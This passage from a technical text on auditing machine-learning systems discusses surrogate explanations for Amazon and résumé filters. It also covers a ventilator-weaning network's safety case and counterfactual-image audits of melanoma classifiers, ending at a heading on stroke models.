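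The more serious question is whether the seller matters to Amazon's system at all. Almost all of Amazon's own brands are also sold by Amazon, so the two features overlap, and hiding features in training rewards overlap. Imagine a shop whose program outputs +1 for its own brands and −1 for everything else, and takes no account of the seller. Code "own brand" and "sold by the shop" as +1 or −1, let each be true of half the products, and let the two agree for 90 per cent of them, which is a correlation of 0.8. If we fit Rule of Thumb in its linear form with squared error, and hide each feature half the time, the best weights satisfy

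$$w_{\text{brand}}+0.4\,w_{\text{seller}}=1,\qquad w_{\text{seller}}+0.4\,w_{\text{brand}}=0.8.$$

The solution has weights of 0.81 for brand and 0.48 for seller. The seller has no effect on the output, but it is the best remaining predictor whenever training hides the brand. If training hid nothing, the weights would be 1 for brand and 0 for seller.

The Markup's removal test suggests that something like this may have happened with the real data. Removing "sold by Amazon" from the forest lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing the random number lowered it by 0.9, so the seller added no detectable information beyond the other features. This does not prove that Amazon ignores the seller, because a system could use two overlapping features when a surrogate would need only one. But it does mean that the Rule of Thumb result alone cannot support a claim that Amazon favours products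 it sells. Rawal and colleagues reply, in effect, that competition law does not always require proof of a causal link. Where it does not, an association may be enough for the regulator.

Their résumé filter shows how an auditor can get closer to a claim about what information a system uses. They asked GPT-4.1-nano to pick out the résumés of information-technology workers from a collection that also included those of teachers, chefs and accountants. To explain its choices, they used another language model, BERT, to convert each piece of text into a list of numbers, then trained Rule of Thumb on those numbers. They also gave Rule of Thumb each candidate's race, gender and political orientation, which the filter had not received as separate inputs. Words connected with computing counted in a candidate's favour, words from other occupations counted against, and the three personal attributes had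 negligible importance.

Following an earlier study of hiring bias, Rawal and colleagues had varied names and political orientation on otherwise identical résumés. This separated a candidate's apparent race from occupation and experience, which might be linked in an employer's own files, so the negligible importance of race is real evidence that the filter made little use of it. But this evidence came from an experiment with altered résumés, not from a record of ordinary use. The filter also only had to distinguish a network administrator from a biology teacher, which leaves little room for prejudice. An employer would need to know how it chooses between two network administrators.

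In an assurance case, recorded outputs can directly support a claim about how a system treated the people or products on file, provided that the records are complete and correctly matched. They can also contradict a provider's account of its system, as the curved lower edge of the COMPAS scores did. A claim that a system ignores race requires a file with every input in it, a surrogate with high fidelity, and a race variable that the other features cannot stand in for. The Chicago police data came closest to meeting these requirements. A claim about what would have happened to one defendant if a single answer had been different requires the system's output on the altered questionnaire, which a file of past cases is unlikely to contain.

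## A ventilator-weaning model: explanations inside a safety case

Jia and colleagues built their own classifier, a neural network that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. Unlike the auditors of COMPAS and Amazon, they could therefore submit any input and inspect every parameter and training record. They then wrote part of a safety case for the classifier, which includes three explanations as evidence. An outside auditor limited to queries could reproduce only one of them.

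### The patients and the network

A patient on invasive ventilation breathes through a tube in the windpipe. Staff who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. The network takes 25 features, including heart rate, level of sedation and ventilator settings, and predicts whether the patient will be ready to have the tube removed (extubation) in the next hour. An output above 0.5 means ventilation should continue.

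The records come from MIMIC-III, a freely available database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. For *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021) began with 8,860 admissions and removed children, patients who died in hospital, and 4,643 admissions in which a feature was missing or obviously wrong. They also removed 137 patients who had needed less than eight hours of support and 249 whose extubation failed, meaning the breathing tube had to be reinserted within 48 hours. That left 2,299 admissions, 231 of them for testing.

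Bedside staff do not know in advance which patients will die or need reintubation, so a hospital would use the network on kinds of patient that the test set excludes. Failed extubations alone made up 9 per cent of the admissions that had passed the earlier filters.

The 2022 paper reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.923. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Logistic regression scored 0.827, a support vector machine 0.826, a single decision tree 0.808, an ordinary neural network 0.784 and a random forest 0.748. The lead over logistic regression is the reason for accepting an opaque model, but it may be smaller than it looks. The random forest did oddly worse than the single tree, which suggests that the rival models could have performed better. The 2021 paper,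 by contrast, describes extensive tuning of the convolutional network.

### From the top goal to the evidence

Jia and colleagues drew their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which works much like the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation described earlier. Rectangles hold the claims, called goals. A strategy describes how a goal divides into smaller ones, circles called solutions point to the evidence, and a diamond marks a branch that still needs work.

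The top goal is that the network meets a single safety requirement: "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The strategy divides this goal by stage of development, from data, through algorithm choice and training, to validation.

| Goal | Evidence offered | What an auditor with queries could do |
|---|---|---|
| The data are relevant, balanced, accurate and complete | None yet | Nothing without the provider's records |
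| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | AUC of six models | Compare the network with a readable model on labelled patients |
| Training respects the safety requirement | Influential training cases | Query two versions of the network, if the provider allows it |
| The software is correctly built | None yet | Very little |
| Performance is adequate | AUC | Recompute it on labelled patients |
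| Predictions rest on valid clinical factors | DeepLIFT feature importance | Use KernelSHAP or permutation importance |
| The network is robust | DiCE counterfactuals for one patient | Repeat the search on many patients |

The performance evidence does not quite match the top goal. AUC measures how well the network ranks cases, but a network that ranks them well can still give its first "ready" signal six hours early or late. A more direct test would run the network on each labelled patient's data hour by hour, note when the output first falls below 0.5, and compare that hour with the actual extubation. Anyone who has suitable records and can query the network for scores or labels could run this test.

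### Influential training cases

The training goal depends on the decision to leave out patients whose extubation failed. Jia and colleagues suspected that staff had removed some of these patients' tubes too early, so the network might learn to recommend the same mistake. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test case where the two disagreed. The network trained without these patients correctly predicted continued ventilation, while the other predicted readiness for extubation.

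To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test case $z_{\text{test}}$ would change if a training case $z$ counted for slightly more:

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A training case with a positive value is harmful, meaning that it makes this prediction worse. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were failed extubations, and among the most influential failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore kept the network trained without them.

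This evidence is weak. Failed extubations would have made up about 10 per cent of the 2021 cohort if they had been kept. If they supplied the same share of training cases, 15 cases drawn at random would include three or more of them about 18 per cent of the time. The choice of test case also biased the result, because the network trained with failed extubations got that case wrong. Including them may have helped with other patients.

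Influence functions require the parameters and the training data, so an outside auditor cannot compute them. But they only approximate the effect of retraining without certain cases, and Jia and colleagues had already done the retraining. A provider could let an auditor query the original and retrained networks on the same labelled patients, including some whose extubation failed, and count how often each recommends extubation too early. That would test the decision on hundreds of patients instead of one, without revealing the parameters.

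### Feature importance and clinical judgement

The evidence for the goal about clinical factors comes from DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. It compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, then assigns the differences to the input features. When the scores were averaged over the data set, the most important features were sedation, the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator mode, the peak pressure during a breath, and PEEP, the pressure that the ventilator maintains between breaths. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking matched what clinicians expected, and several of the top features appear on a published weaning checklist.

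The ranking depends on the reference input, which combined the lowest value of each feature in the data. Probably no patient has had the lowest heart rate, blood pressure, age and oxygen level at once, and a more realistic reference might produce a different order. It is also unclear whether the clinicians would have objected to a wrong ranking. Tests with planted flaws can measure this.

DeepLIFT requires access to the activity inside the network, so an outsider would need a different method. *Explainable machine learning approach to predict extubation in critically ill ventilated patients*, a study from central Taiwan, used SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots to explain a similar model. KernelSHAP only requires querying the model, but replacing omitted features with other patients' values could produce a mean airway pressure below the PEEP, which is physically impossible.

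Neither method can show whether the network has learned to recognise readiness or to predict what staff will do. Clinicians choose the ventilator mode, lower the PEEP and order breathing trials, often because they already think the patient is nearly ready. A network could get a high AUC by detecting those decisions, and its feature ranking would still match a weaning checklist. This matters because Jia and colleagues (2021) wanted the tool to prompt staff to begin a spontaneous breathing trial, in which the patient breathes with little or no help. If the network predicts readiness only after a successful trial, the prompt comes too late. The counterfactuals in the safety case give some reason to worry about this.

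### The robustness claim

Those counterfactuals come from DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed to give people several different ways of changing a decision. It looks for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ at once:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \frac1k\sum_{i}\mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k).$$

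The first two terms have the same roles as in Wachter and colleagues' search, and the third rewards counterfactuals that differ from one another. Jia and colleagues published three counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman whom the network would have kept on the ventilator.

| | Patient | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breathing trial | No result | Successful | Successful | Successful |
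| Ventilator mode | CMV/assist | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV | SIMV/PSV |
| Spontaneous breaths per minute | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Other features changed | | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total features changed | | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

They concluded that the prediction was robust for this patient, because at least five features had to change to reverse it. But the search established only that five changes were enough. Let $d^*(x)$ be the distance from the patient to the nearest input with a different decision. Any counterfactual $x'$ that a search finds proves that

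$$d^*(x)\le d(x,x'),$$

whereas a robustness claim needs a lower limit, $d^*(x)\ge r$ for some stated $r$. A nearer counterfactual may exist that the search missed.

DiCE has several features that make this likely. Its original version starts from random points and follows gradients on an objective with many local minima. The diversity term pushes the counterfactuals apart, and Mothilal and colleagues found that this left them farther from the original input than counterfactuals from methods without the term. A final step undoes small, unnecessary changes, but only to continuous features, so it would never restore the original ventilator mode or breathing-trial result. Jia and colleagues write that a method that does not keep counterfactuals close to the original should not be used to assess robustness. They chose DiCE because it also offers diversity, which helps a clinician looking for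 options but makes the method less suitable for testing robustness.

Thirty more queries would have found the smallest set of the third counterfactual's five changes that reverses the prediction, with one query for each combination that includes at least one change but not all five. Some of the changes may have had no effect on the decision, because they are as small as lowering oxygen saturation from 98 to 96 and raising the volume of each breath from 541 to 560. If changing the breathing trial result alone reverses the prediction, the minimum is one feature, not five. One of the queries would change the other four features and leave the trial at "no result", which would help show whether the network relies on a completed trial. The first and third counterfactuals also need checking because they combine a successful spontaneous breathing trial with a spontaneous breathing rate of zero, which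 is hard to imagine in a real patient.

The safety case also uses "robust" in two senses. The first is that small changes in the input do not change the prediction, and here the size of the changes matters more than their number. The second is that the network does not rely too heavily on any single feature. An auditor could test the second sense directly by varying one feature at a time. Trying 20 values of each of the 25 features, for example, would take 500 queries, while testing every pair of features with the same values would take 120,000.

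An outsider could reproduce only this one of the three explanations. According to InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE*, the software now includes random, genetic and nearest-neighbour searches that work on any classifier. The nearest-neighbour search picks counterfactuals from existing patients instead of inventing them, so it requires access to patient records.

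### How many patients are enough?

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient cannot establish robustness, and suggest computing a robustness score from the counterfactual distances of many patients. That would fix the small sample, but the average distance would still be only an upper limit on the true average, because each patient's distance is an upper limit on the true one.

Counting failures is easier to interpret. The auditor fixes a distance $r$, draws $n$ patients at random, and searches around each for a reversed decision within $r$. If a proportion $p$ of all patients would fail this test, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

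$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 300 patients, the bound is about 1 per cent, as it was for the clinic's 300 X-rays. One failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6 per cent. With one patient and no failure, the bound is 95 per cent, so the single patient in the safety case does not rule out a network that fails for almost everyone else.

The formula assumes independent draws from the patients the hospital will treat. Fifty hourly records from one patient do not count as fifty patients, and a sample from Boston may not represent a hospital in Bradford. The bound also covers only failures that the search can find. A weak search will produce a reassuring number, so the auditor should report the method and the number of queries per patient with the result.

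### Intervals for LIME and SHAP scores

The remaining question for an auditor who replaces DeepLIFT with a query-based attribution is how far to trust the scores. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so two runs on the same patient can disagree. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat the scores $\phi$ as uncertain quantities and model each of the classifier's outputs as

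$$f(z)=\phi\cdot z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right).$$

The error term $\varepsilon$ allows for larger misses on invented inputs with a low weight $\pi_x(z)$. The calculation gives the same scores as LIME or KernelSHAP, but adds a credible interval to each, a range that should contain the score with a stated probability such as 95 per cent. It also estimates how many more queries the auditor needs. After $S$ initial queries, pinning each score down to within $W$ on either side with 95 per cent probability takes about

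$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

further queries, where $s^2$ is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. Suppose that 200 queries give $s^2=0.05$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$. Getting within 0.04 then takes about 760 more, and getting within 0.02 takes about 3,640 more. An auditor who pays for each query can use this to decide whether the explanation is worth the cost.

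Slack and colleagues tested the intervals on a random forest trained on the COMPAS records. The target value was the score from the same method with 10,000 queries. Intervals based on 100 queries contained the target 95.5 per cent of the time for LIME and 87.9 per cent for KernelSHAP, so the KernelSHAP intervals were somewhat too narrow. Because the target came from the same method, the intervals measure the effect of using a small sample, not whether a linear surrogate suits the classifier.

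The lender described earlier requires both a job and an account. With enough queries, the intervals around the surrogate's linear coefficients would shrink almost to zero, but the surrogate would still be off by 0.1 on every score. The Bayesian method reports the size of this misfit separately, through the error term, and an auditor should quote both the intervals and the error term. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a 2026 post in the newsletter *Burden of Proof*, describes a medical version of the problem, in which two biomarkers interact with age in a risk model and a LIME chart lists the biomarkers but omits the interaction.

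### Regions where an explanation holds

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, deal with misfit more directly. They take an explanation $e$ made for one input $x_0$, such as a LIME surrogate, and look for the largest box around $x_0$ in which its fidelity stays at or above a threshold $\theta$:

$$\max\ w\quad\text{such that}\quad 1-|f(x)-e(x)|\ge\theta\ \text{ whenever }\ \max_k|x_k-x_{0,k}|\le w.$$

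The algorithm queries points in a trial box, enlarges the box if they all meet the threshold, and shrinks it if any fails. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds and returns the largest box that passed. The simplest version spreads its queries evenly. A more elaborate version, which works better with thousands of features, concentrates them where fidelity has been lowest so far.

The certificate is probabilistic because the queries only sample the box. If the explanation fails in a share $F$ of the box, $Q$ evenly spread queries will hit at least one failure with probability at least $1-e^{-QF}$. For 300 queries and a share of 1 per cent, this bound is 95 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 patients. The queries can easily miss smaller pockets of failure.

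On credit data with 23 features, LIME's certified boxes were usually larger than SHAP's. But for one applicant, LIME's fidelity was below the 0.75 threshold even at the applicant's own record, so there was no box to certify. Without the fidelity check, the applicant would have received a list of reasons that looked normal.

The same method can supply the lower limit that the ventilator safety case lacks. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that certifying a classifier's robustness is a special case of their method in which the explanation is constant. For the patient with an output of 0.93, this means setting $e(x)=0.93$ everywhere and choosing a threshold just above 0.57. An input can then pass only if the network's output is above 0.5, so the network still recommends ventilation throughout the certified box. The result is still only probable, and many points in the box will combine readings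 that no patient could have. Ventilator modes and trial results also do not fit naturally into a box, so an auditor would have to certify a separate box for each combination of interest. Even so, a certified box provides evidence that the decision boundary is some distance away, which a counterfactual cannot do.

### What to document

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient. They say that their evidence does not justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. An explanation also cannot justify the choices that produced the model. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that the reasons for a feature's importance trace back to decisions people made during training. One such decision here was to leave out failed extubations, which an auditor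 can discover from documents or by asking. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, accordingly interview everyone involved in a system and examine its data and results, though they recognise that outsiders may not get access to critical information.

*The Explainability Trilemma*, a second 2026 post in *Burden of Proof*, gives more specific advice on explanations. It starts from a 2025 theorem by Shrisha Rao that an explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs. This disagreement matters for an assurance case if the system will meet those inputs in use. The post recommends that the case state how much explanation error the developers have accepted, which inputs the fidelity claim covers, how the operator will notice when real inputs move outside that range, and what people will use the explanation for.

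For a KernelSHAP ranking of the ventilator features, the first entry could give the surrogate's average error alongside the credible intervals. The second might limit the claim to adults with complete records and to the ventilator modes in the Boston data. The third could require a warning whenever a patient falls outside those limits or the hospital buys ventilators with different modes. The last would set how much error is tolerable for each use, since a review board comparing the ranking with a checklist needs only roughly the right order, while a doctor about to remove a breathing tube needs an explanation that is correct for that patient.

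## Skin-lesion classifiers: altered images judged by dermatologists

Every input to the ventilator network has a name that clinicians understand, so its developers could present a counterfactual as a short list of changed values. An image classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, and a doctor could not interpret a list of changed pixels. An auditor who wants counterfactuals for photographs therefore has to produce whole new pictures, and someone then has to describe the differences in words.

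In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. A generative image model altered photographs of lesions until the classifier's decision changed, and two dermatologists then recorded what differed. The final version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

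### Three research models and two apps

| Classifier | What it is | How the auditors got it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Research model, rebuilt from the training data of a well-known 2017 classifier | Published weights |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Research model, with a later version approved for use in Europe | Published weights |
| SIIM-ISIC | Research model, a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Retrained it themselves |
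| Scanoma | Public smartphone app | Unpacked the app's installation file |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Public smartphone app | Unpacked the app's installation file |

ModelDerm's developers would not release the weights of its latest version because of commercial plans, and the developers of other prominent classifiers also declined. The audit therefore covers only a predecessor of the approved product.

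The images came from two collections. ISIC, an archive of skin images, supplied 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that reveals deeper layers of the skin. Fitzpatrick17k, a collection drawn from online atlases, supplied 889 ordinary photographs. DeGrave and colleagues also measured the five classifiers' accuracy on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics that none of them could have trained on, and none performed satisfactorily.

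### Drawing the same lesion with a different decision

The audit adapts a technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. It divides the classifier's output $f$, which runs from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant), into ten bands. A generator $G$ receives an image $x$ and a target band $c$, and learns to return a version of $x$ whose output falls in that band. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb E\bigl[D(G(x,c))\bigr]+3\,\mathbb E\bigl[\lVert x-G(x,b)\rVert_1+\lVert x-G(G(x,c),b)\rVert_1\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(t_c\,\Vert\,f(G(x,c))\bigr)\bigr].$$

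The first term rewards realism, as scored by a second network $D$ trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. The second keeps the changes small. If the original image falls in band $b$, setting the target to $b$ should leave the image unchanged, and altering the image and then setting the target to $b$ should restore it. The last term penalises outputs far from $t_c$, the centre of the target band.

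DeGrave and colleagues chose the weight of 3 on the second term by judgement. The original technique used 100, and they lowered it until people could see the changes. This helps the dermatologists, but the pairs therefore don't show the smallest change that would reverse a decision.

They made a benign and a malignant version of each image and compared the two, so that any blur or tint the generator adds to every image cancels out. They also fixed a fault in the original technique, whose network $D$ compared each generated image with real images from the same output band. This encouraged the generator to copy anything common in that band, even if the classifier ignored it. To demonstrate the fault, they trained a classifier on images without added marks, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The original technique altered the dot along with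 the lesion, while the fixed version left the dot unchanged.

The dot test checked only for false alarms involving a mark unrelated to the lesion. Features of real lesions are harder to separate from one another. If dark lesions usually contain several colours, a generator drawing a realistic dark lesion may add colours even if the classifier doesn't respond to them.

### Two readers and 960 pairs

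DeGrave and colleagues used an original image only if its altered versions reversed the decision of all five classifiers and neither dermatologist saw obvious flaws in them. Only 92 images from Fitzpatrick17k qualified, and the researchers added 100 from ISIC. With five classifiers, the 192 images made 960 pairs.

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years' experience, examined every pair. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version the classifier had labeled malignant. They chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed the differences and said which image had more of each feature. They used their own words for the first 100 pairs. The team grouped these descriptions into a standard list for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add to it. At about half an hour for 20 pairs, the work would take each of them about 24 hours.

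The tally for a feature is the share of readings that record it in a given direction, averaged over both readers. If one reader notes a pinker malignant version in 30 of 100 pairs and the other in 10, the average is 20 per cent. A feature counts as a signal in the audit only if one direction is more than twice as common as the other, so pinkness would count as a malignant signal if the average in the opposite direction were below 10 per cent.

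### Medical signs and shortcuts

| Feature | Effect on the output | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists read it the same way |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Recognised warning sign |
| Atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of lines | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Recognised sign in dermoscopic images |
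| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards malignant, most prominently for SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Debatable |
| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in photographs | No established use |
| Visible skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Pinker image | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards malignant for Scanoma | Probably lighting or colour balance |
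| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in ordinary photographs | Skin tone, lighting or both |

Darker lesion pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier, and the readers noted it in most pairs. ModelDerm's exception probably arose because it had never trained on dermoscopic images.

Some features are hard to classify as medical signs or shortcuts. The preprint says that brown spots may indicate age or sun exposure but appear in no diagnostic guideline. DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024) cites evidence from a later study that sun-damaged skin surrounds melanomas more often than it surrounds harmless moles. A classifier that responds to the spots may therefore be using real information, though it could also give false alarms for people with a lot of sun damage. The case for hair as a medical sign is weaker. Roxana Daneshjou,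 one of the dermatologists behind the audit, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin.

The pairs also help to sort a classifier's mistakes by whether a dermatologist would have shared its concern. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy. Scanoma raised another false alarm on an image where the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, which no dermatologist would take as a warning.

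### Testing the pink tint separately

A tally of differences between generated images is indirect evidence, so DeGrave and colleagues tested one feature, colour, without the generator. Software can change an image's colour precisely while leaving everything else in place. They shifted the tint of all 20,260 ISIC images in a range of directions and compared each classifier's output before and after. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's outputs towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' records had suggested. The largest average change for any tint was a 0.17 fall in DeepDerm's output.

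This is the audit's best evidence for a particular shortcut, because it comes from changing one thing in real photographs. For an assurance case, though, the average change is less useful than the number of decisions that a plausible change in lighting would reverse. An auditor could count those by querying the classifier for its labels.

The same approach failed for darkness, because the thesis's three ways of changing an image's brightness led to different conclusions about the classifiers. The audit therefore could not determine whether the darker skin in the malignant versions reflected skin tone or poor lighting. Sensitivity to either would be a concern. Camera makers have often tuned exposure for light skin, so a classifier that is sensitive to lighting may also perform worse on dark skin.

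### What the audit needed from inside the classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues needed more than queries. To improve the generator, training has to work out how a small change in its parameters $\theta$ would affect the classifier's output on the generated image $\tilde x$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\tilde x}\cdot\frac{\partial\tilde x}{\partial\theta}.$$

The first factor on the right is the classifier's gradient with respect to every pixel. To get it, the team extracted the network files from the two apps and rebuilt the networks in their own software. Where a step had no usable gradient, they substituted a close approximation that had one. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt networks' outputs correlated with the originals' at 0.99 for Scanoma and 0.96 for ModelDerm.

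Estimating those gradients from queries would be impractical at this scale. Slightly changing each of the 150,528 pixel values in turn takes that many queries per image, and each generator trained on about ten million images, counting repeats, so training one would take more than a trillion queries. Estimates from a few random changes would need fewer queries but be much noisier. The extraction also worked only because both apps stored their networks on the phone. It would not work on a classifier that runs on the provider's server, because the user has no network file to unpack.

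The generated images are therefore not a model-agnostic explanation under the definition used so far. An auditor who could only query the classifier could still carry out the other steps, which are checking that an altered image reverses the decision, showing pairs to dermatologists, tallying their answers and shifting the tint of real photographs. The auditor could also generate images using gradients from a surrogate, submit each one to the real classifier and discard those that failed to reverse its decision.

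### Why a heat map would not have been enough

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each part of an image by its importance to the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues tried KernelSHAP, which needs only queries to the classifier, and Expected Gradients and Grad-CAM, which need access to its internals. KernelSHAP took 100,000 samples and about an hour per image. From all three methods, the team learned only that the classifier may focus on the lesion, and even that depended on the method. They illustrate this with a few images and one classifier, so it is not a systematic comparison, but there is a more general reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

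A saliency map shows where in an image a classifier responds, but not which property it responds to. If one classifier responds to how dark a lesion is and another to how many colours it contains, their maps can show the same bright patch, because both features occupy the same pixels. Using separate colours for positive and negative effects would show whether the patch raised or lowered the output, but still not which property mattered. A pink tint over the whole picture has no particular location to highlight. A map also cannot easily show that something is missing, such as the skin grooves in Scanoma's false alarm.

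Grad-CAM is nevertheless one of the two most common explanation techniques in dermatology, according to a survey cited in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from moles, with a classifier's help on either their first or second attempt. Grad-CAM maps did not help them notice the classifier's errors. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 15.3 percentage points when it came with a map and by 14.6 points when it came with only a prediction and a confidence level.

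### What the altered images can miss

Most pairs that a dermatologist sees may differ in several ways at once, and the tally does not show which difference or combination of differences reversed the decision. Tint was the only feature that the audit isolated successfully. Two more queries per pair would separate the effect of the lesion from that of the surrounding skin. Because both versions show the same lesion in the same place, an auditor could swap the lesions between the malignant and benign versions and see whether the decision changes with the lesion or with the skin. This would take 1,920 queries for all 960 pairs, although visible seams could affect some results.

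Features missing from the tally are a bigger problem. *DISSECT* (2021) points out that Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration finds only one way to change the classifier's decision, so a feature that it leaves unchanged may still affect the output, as with race in the law-school network. The generator may also be unable to draw the feature that matters. DeGrave warns that it may rarely alter a lesion's size, a standard warning sign of melanoma, because its design resembles that of an earlier image generator that struggles with large changes of shape.

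Rare features are also easy to miss, and they can matter a lot. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment on surgical ink, which doctors use to mark the skin. The ink reduced a certified classifier's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly identifies, from 84.1 to 45.8 per cent. An auditor who suspects ink should add it to photographs and query the classifier, because its absence from a tally proves very little. The stroke-model experiment in the next section tests whether explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspects.

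The results are also limited to what the readers notice and can describe. Classifiers can predict a person's sex from a retinal photograph, which eye doctors find difficult, so a skin classifier might also use patterns that dermatologists overlook. The two readers usually agreed on a feature's direction but not on how often it appeared. The count also depends on how common the feature is, how easily the generator draws it and how visible the change is. It is therefore poor evidence that one feature matters more than another.

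Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most often about which version of an image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma, so agreement with dermatologists is not a substitute for accuracy.

### A later audit that needs only outputs

Image generators have improved since 2023. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study of retinal images, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated counterfactuals from real scans. But most of the newer methods still need the classifier's gradients, and *FiRe* (2026) describes several that use them to steer the image. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, but describes that setting as much more challenging because the available signal is weaker.

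Rahman and colleagues avoid the difficulty by training the generator without the classifier. Their generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. It has seven settings, one for each sign on a dermatologists' checklist. The auditor raises one setting from 0 to 1, keeps the others and the starting noise fixed, and submits the resulting images to the classifier. The main analysis uses 5,376 images, which can be used to test any classifier that returns scores.

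Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma score of all 15 classifiers trained on one collection and all six trained on another. For the first group, the average rise in log-odds was 3.12, enough to raise an output from 10 per cent to about 72 per cent. Changing only the colour target also changed the scores. Both results agree with the earlier audit, although these classifiers were research networks, not public apps.

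Adjusting the setting for one sign also changes other signs. When a separate network scored the images, raising the pigmentation setting increased the score for blue-white veil by 7.2 standard deviations and the score for pigmentation by only 3.2. A later analysis attributed no more than 18 per cent of the effect on melanoma scores to the veil, but it left most of the variation in those scores unexplained.

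Rahman and colleagues also tested their audit on classifiers that they had trained to recognise a single sign, so that they knew the right answer. In the first test, the audit did not identify the veil as the target of a classifier trained to detect it, because the training images labelled high and low for veil differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil. After this failure, the team redesigned the test, matching the images on the other six signs and training 16 new classifiers covering four signs. The audit identified the target of every one, but the labels came from the same network that had labelled the generator's training images. With labels from a second network, the audit succeeded for three signs, and the fourth had too few images to test.

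The team trained another 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so these had no real signs of melanoma to learn. Even so, 11 of them responded more to pigmentation than to any other sign the team could test reliably. The response was weak, about a quarter of the average for classifiers trained on the real labels, after adjusting for the spread of each classifier's scores. DeGrave and colleagues had no such comparison. Darker pigmentation ranked first in all five of their tallies, but some of that may reflect how easily a change in darkness alters any image classifier's score. Running their full procedure on a classifier trained with shuffled labels would show how much.

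The newer audit cannot confirm the earlier findings about hair, skin grooves or brown spots, because its seven settings describe only the lesion. It also had no dermatologists to check what the generated images show. An auditor who can only query the classifier could combine the two approaches by generating pairs of images without using the classifier, keeping the pairs whose two images it classifies differently, and asking dermatologists to describe those pairs without telling them which setting had changed.

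## Stroke prediction models: a blinded search for planted flaws

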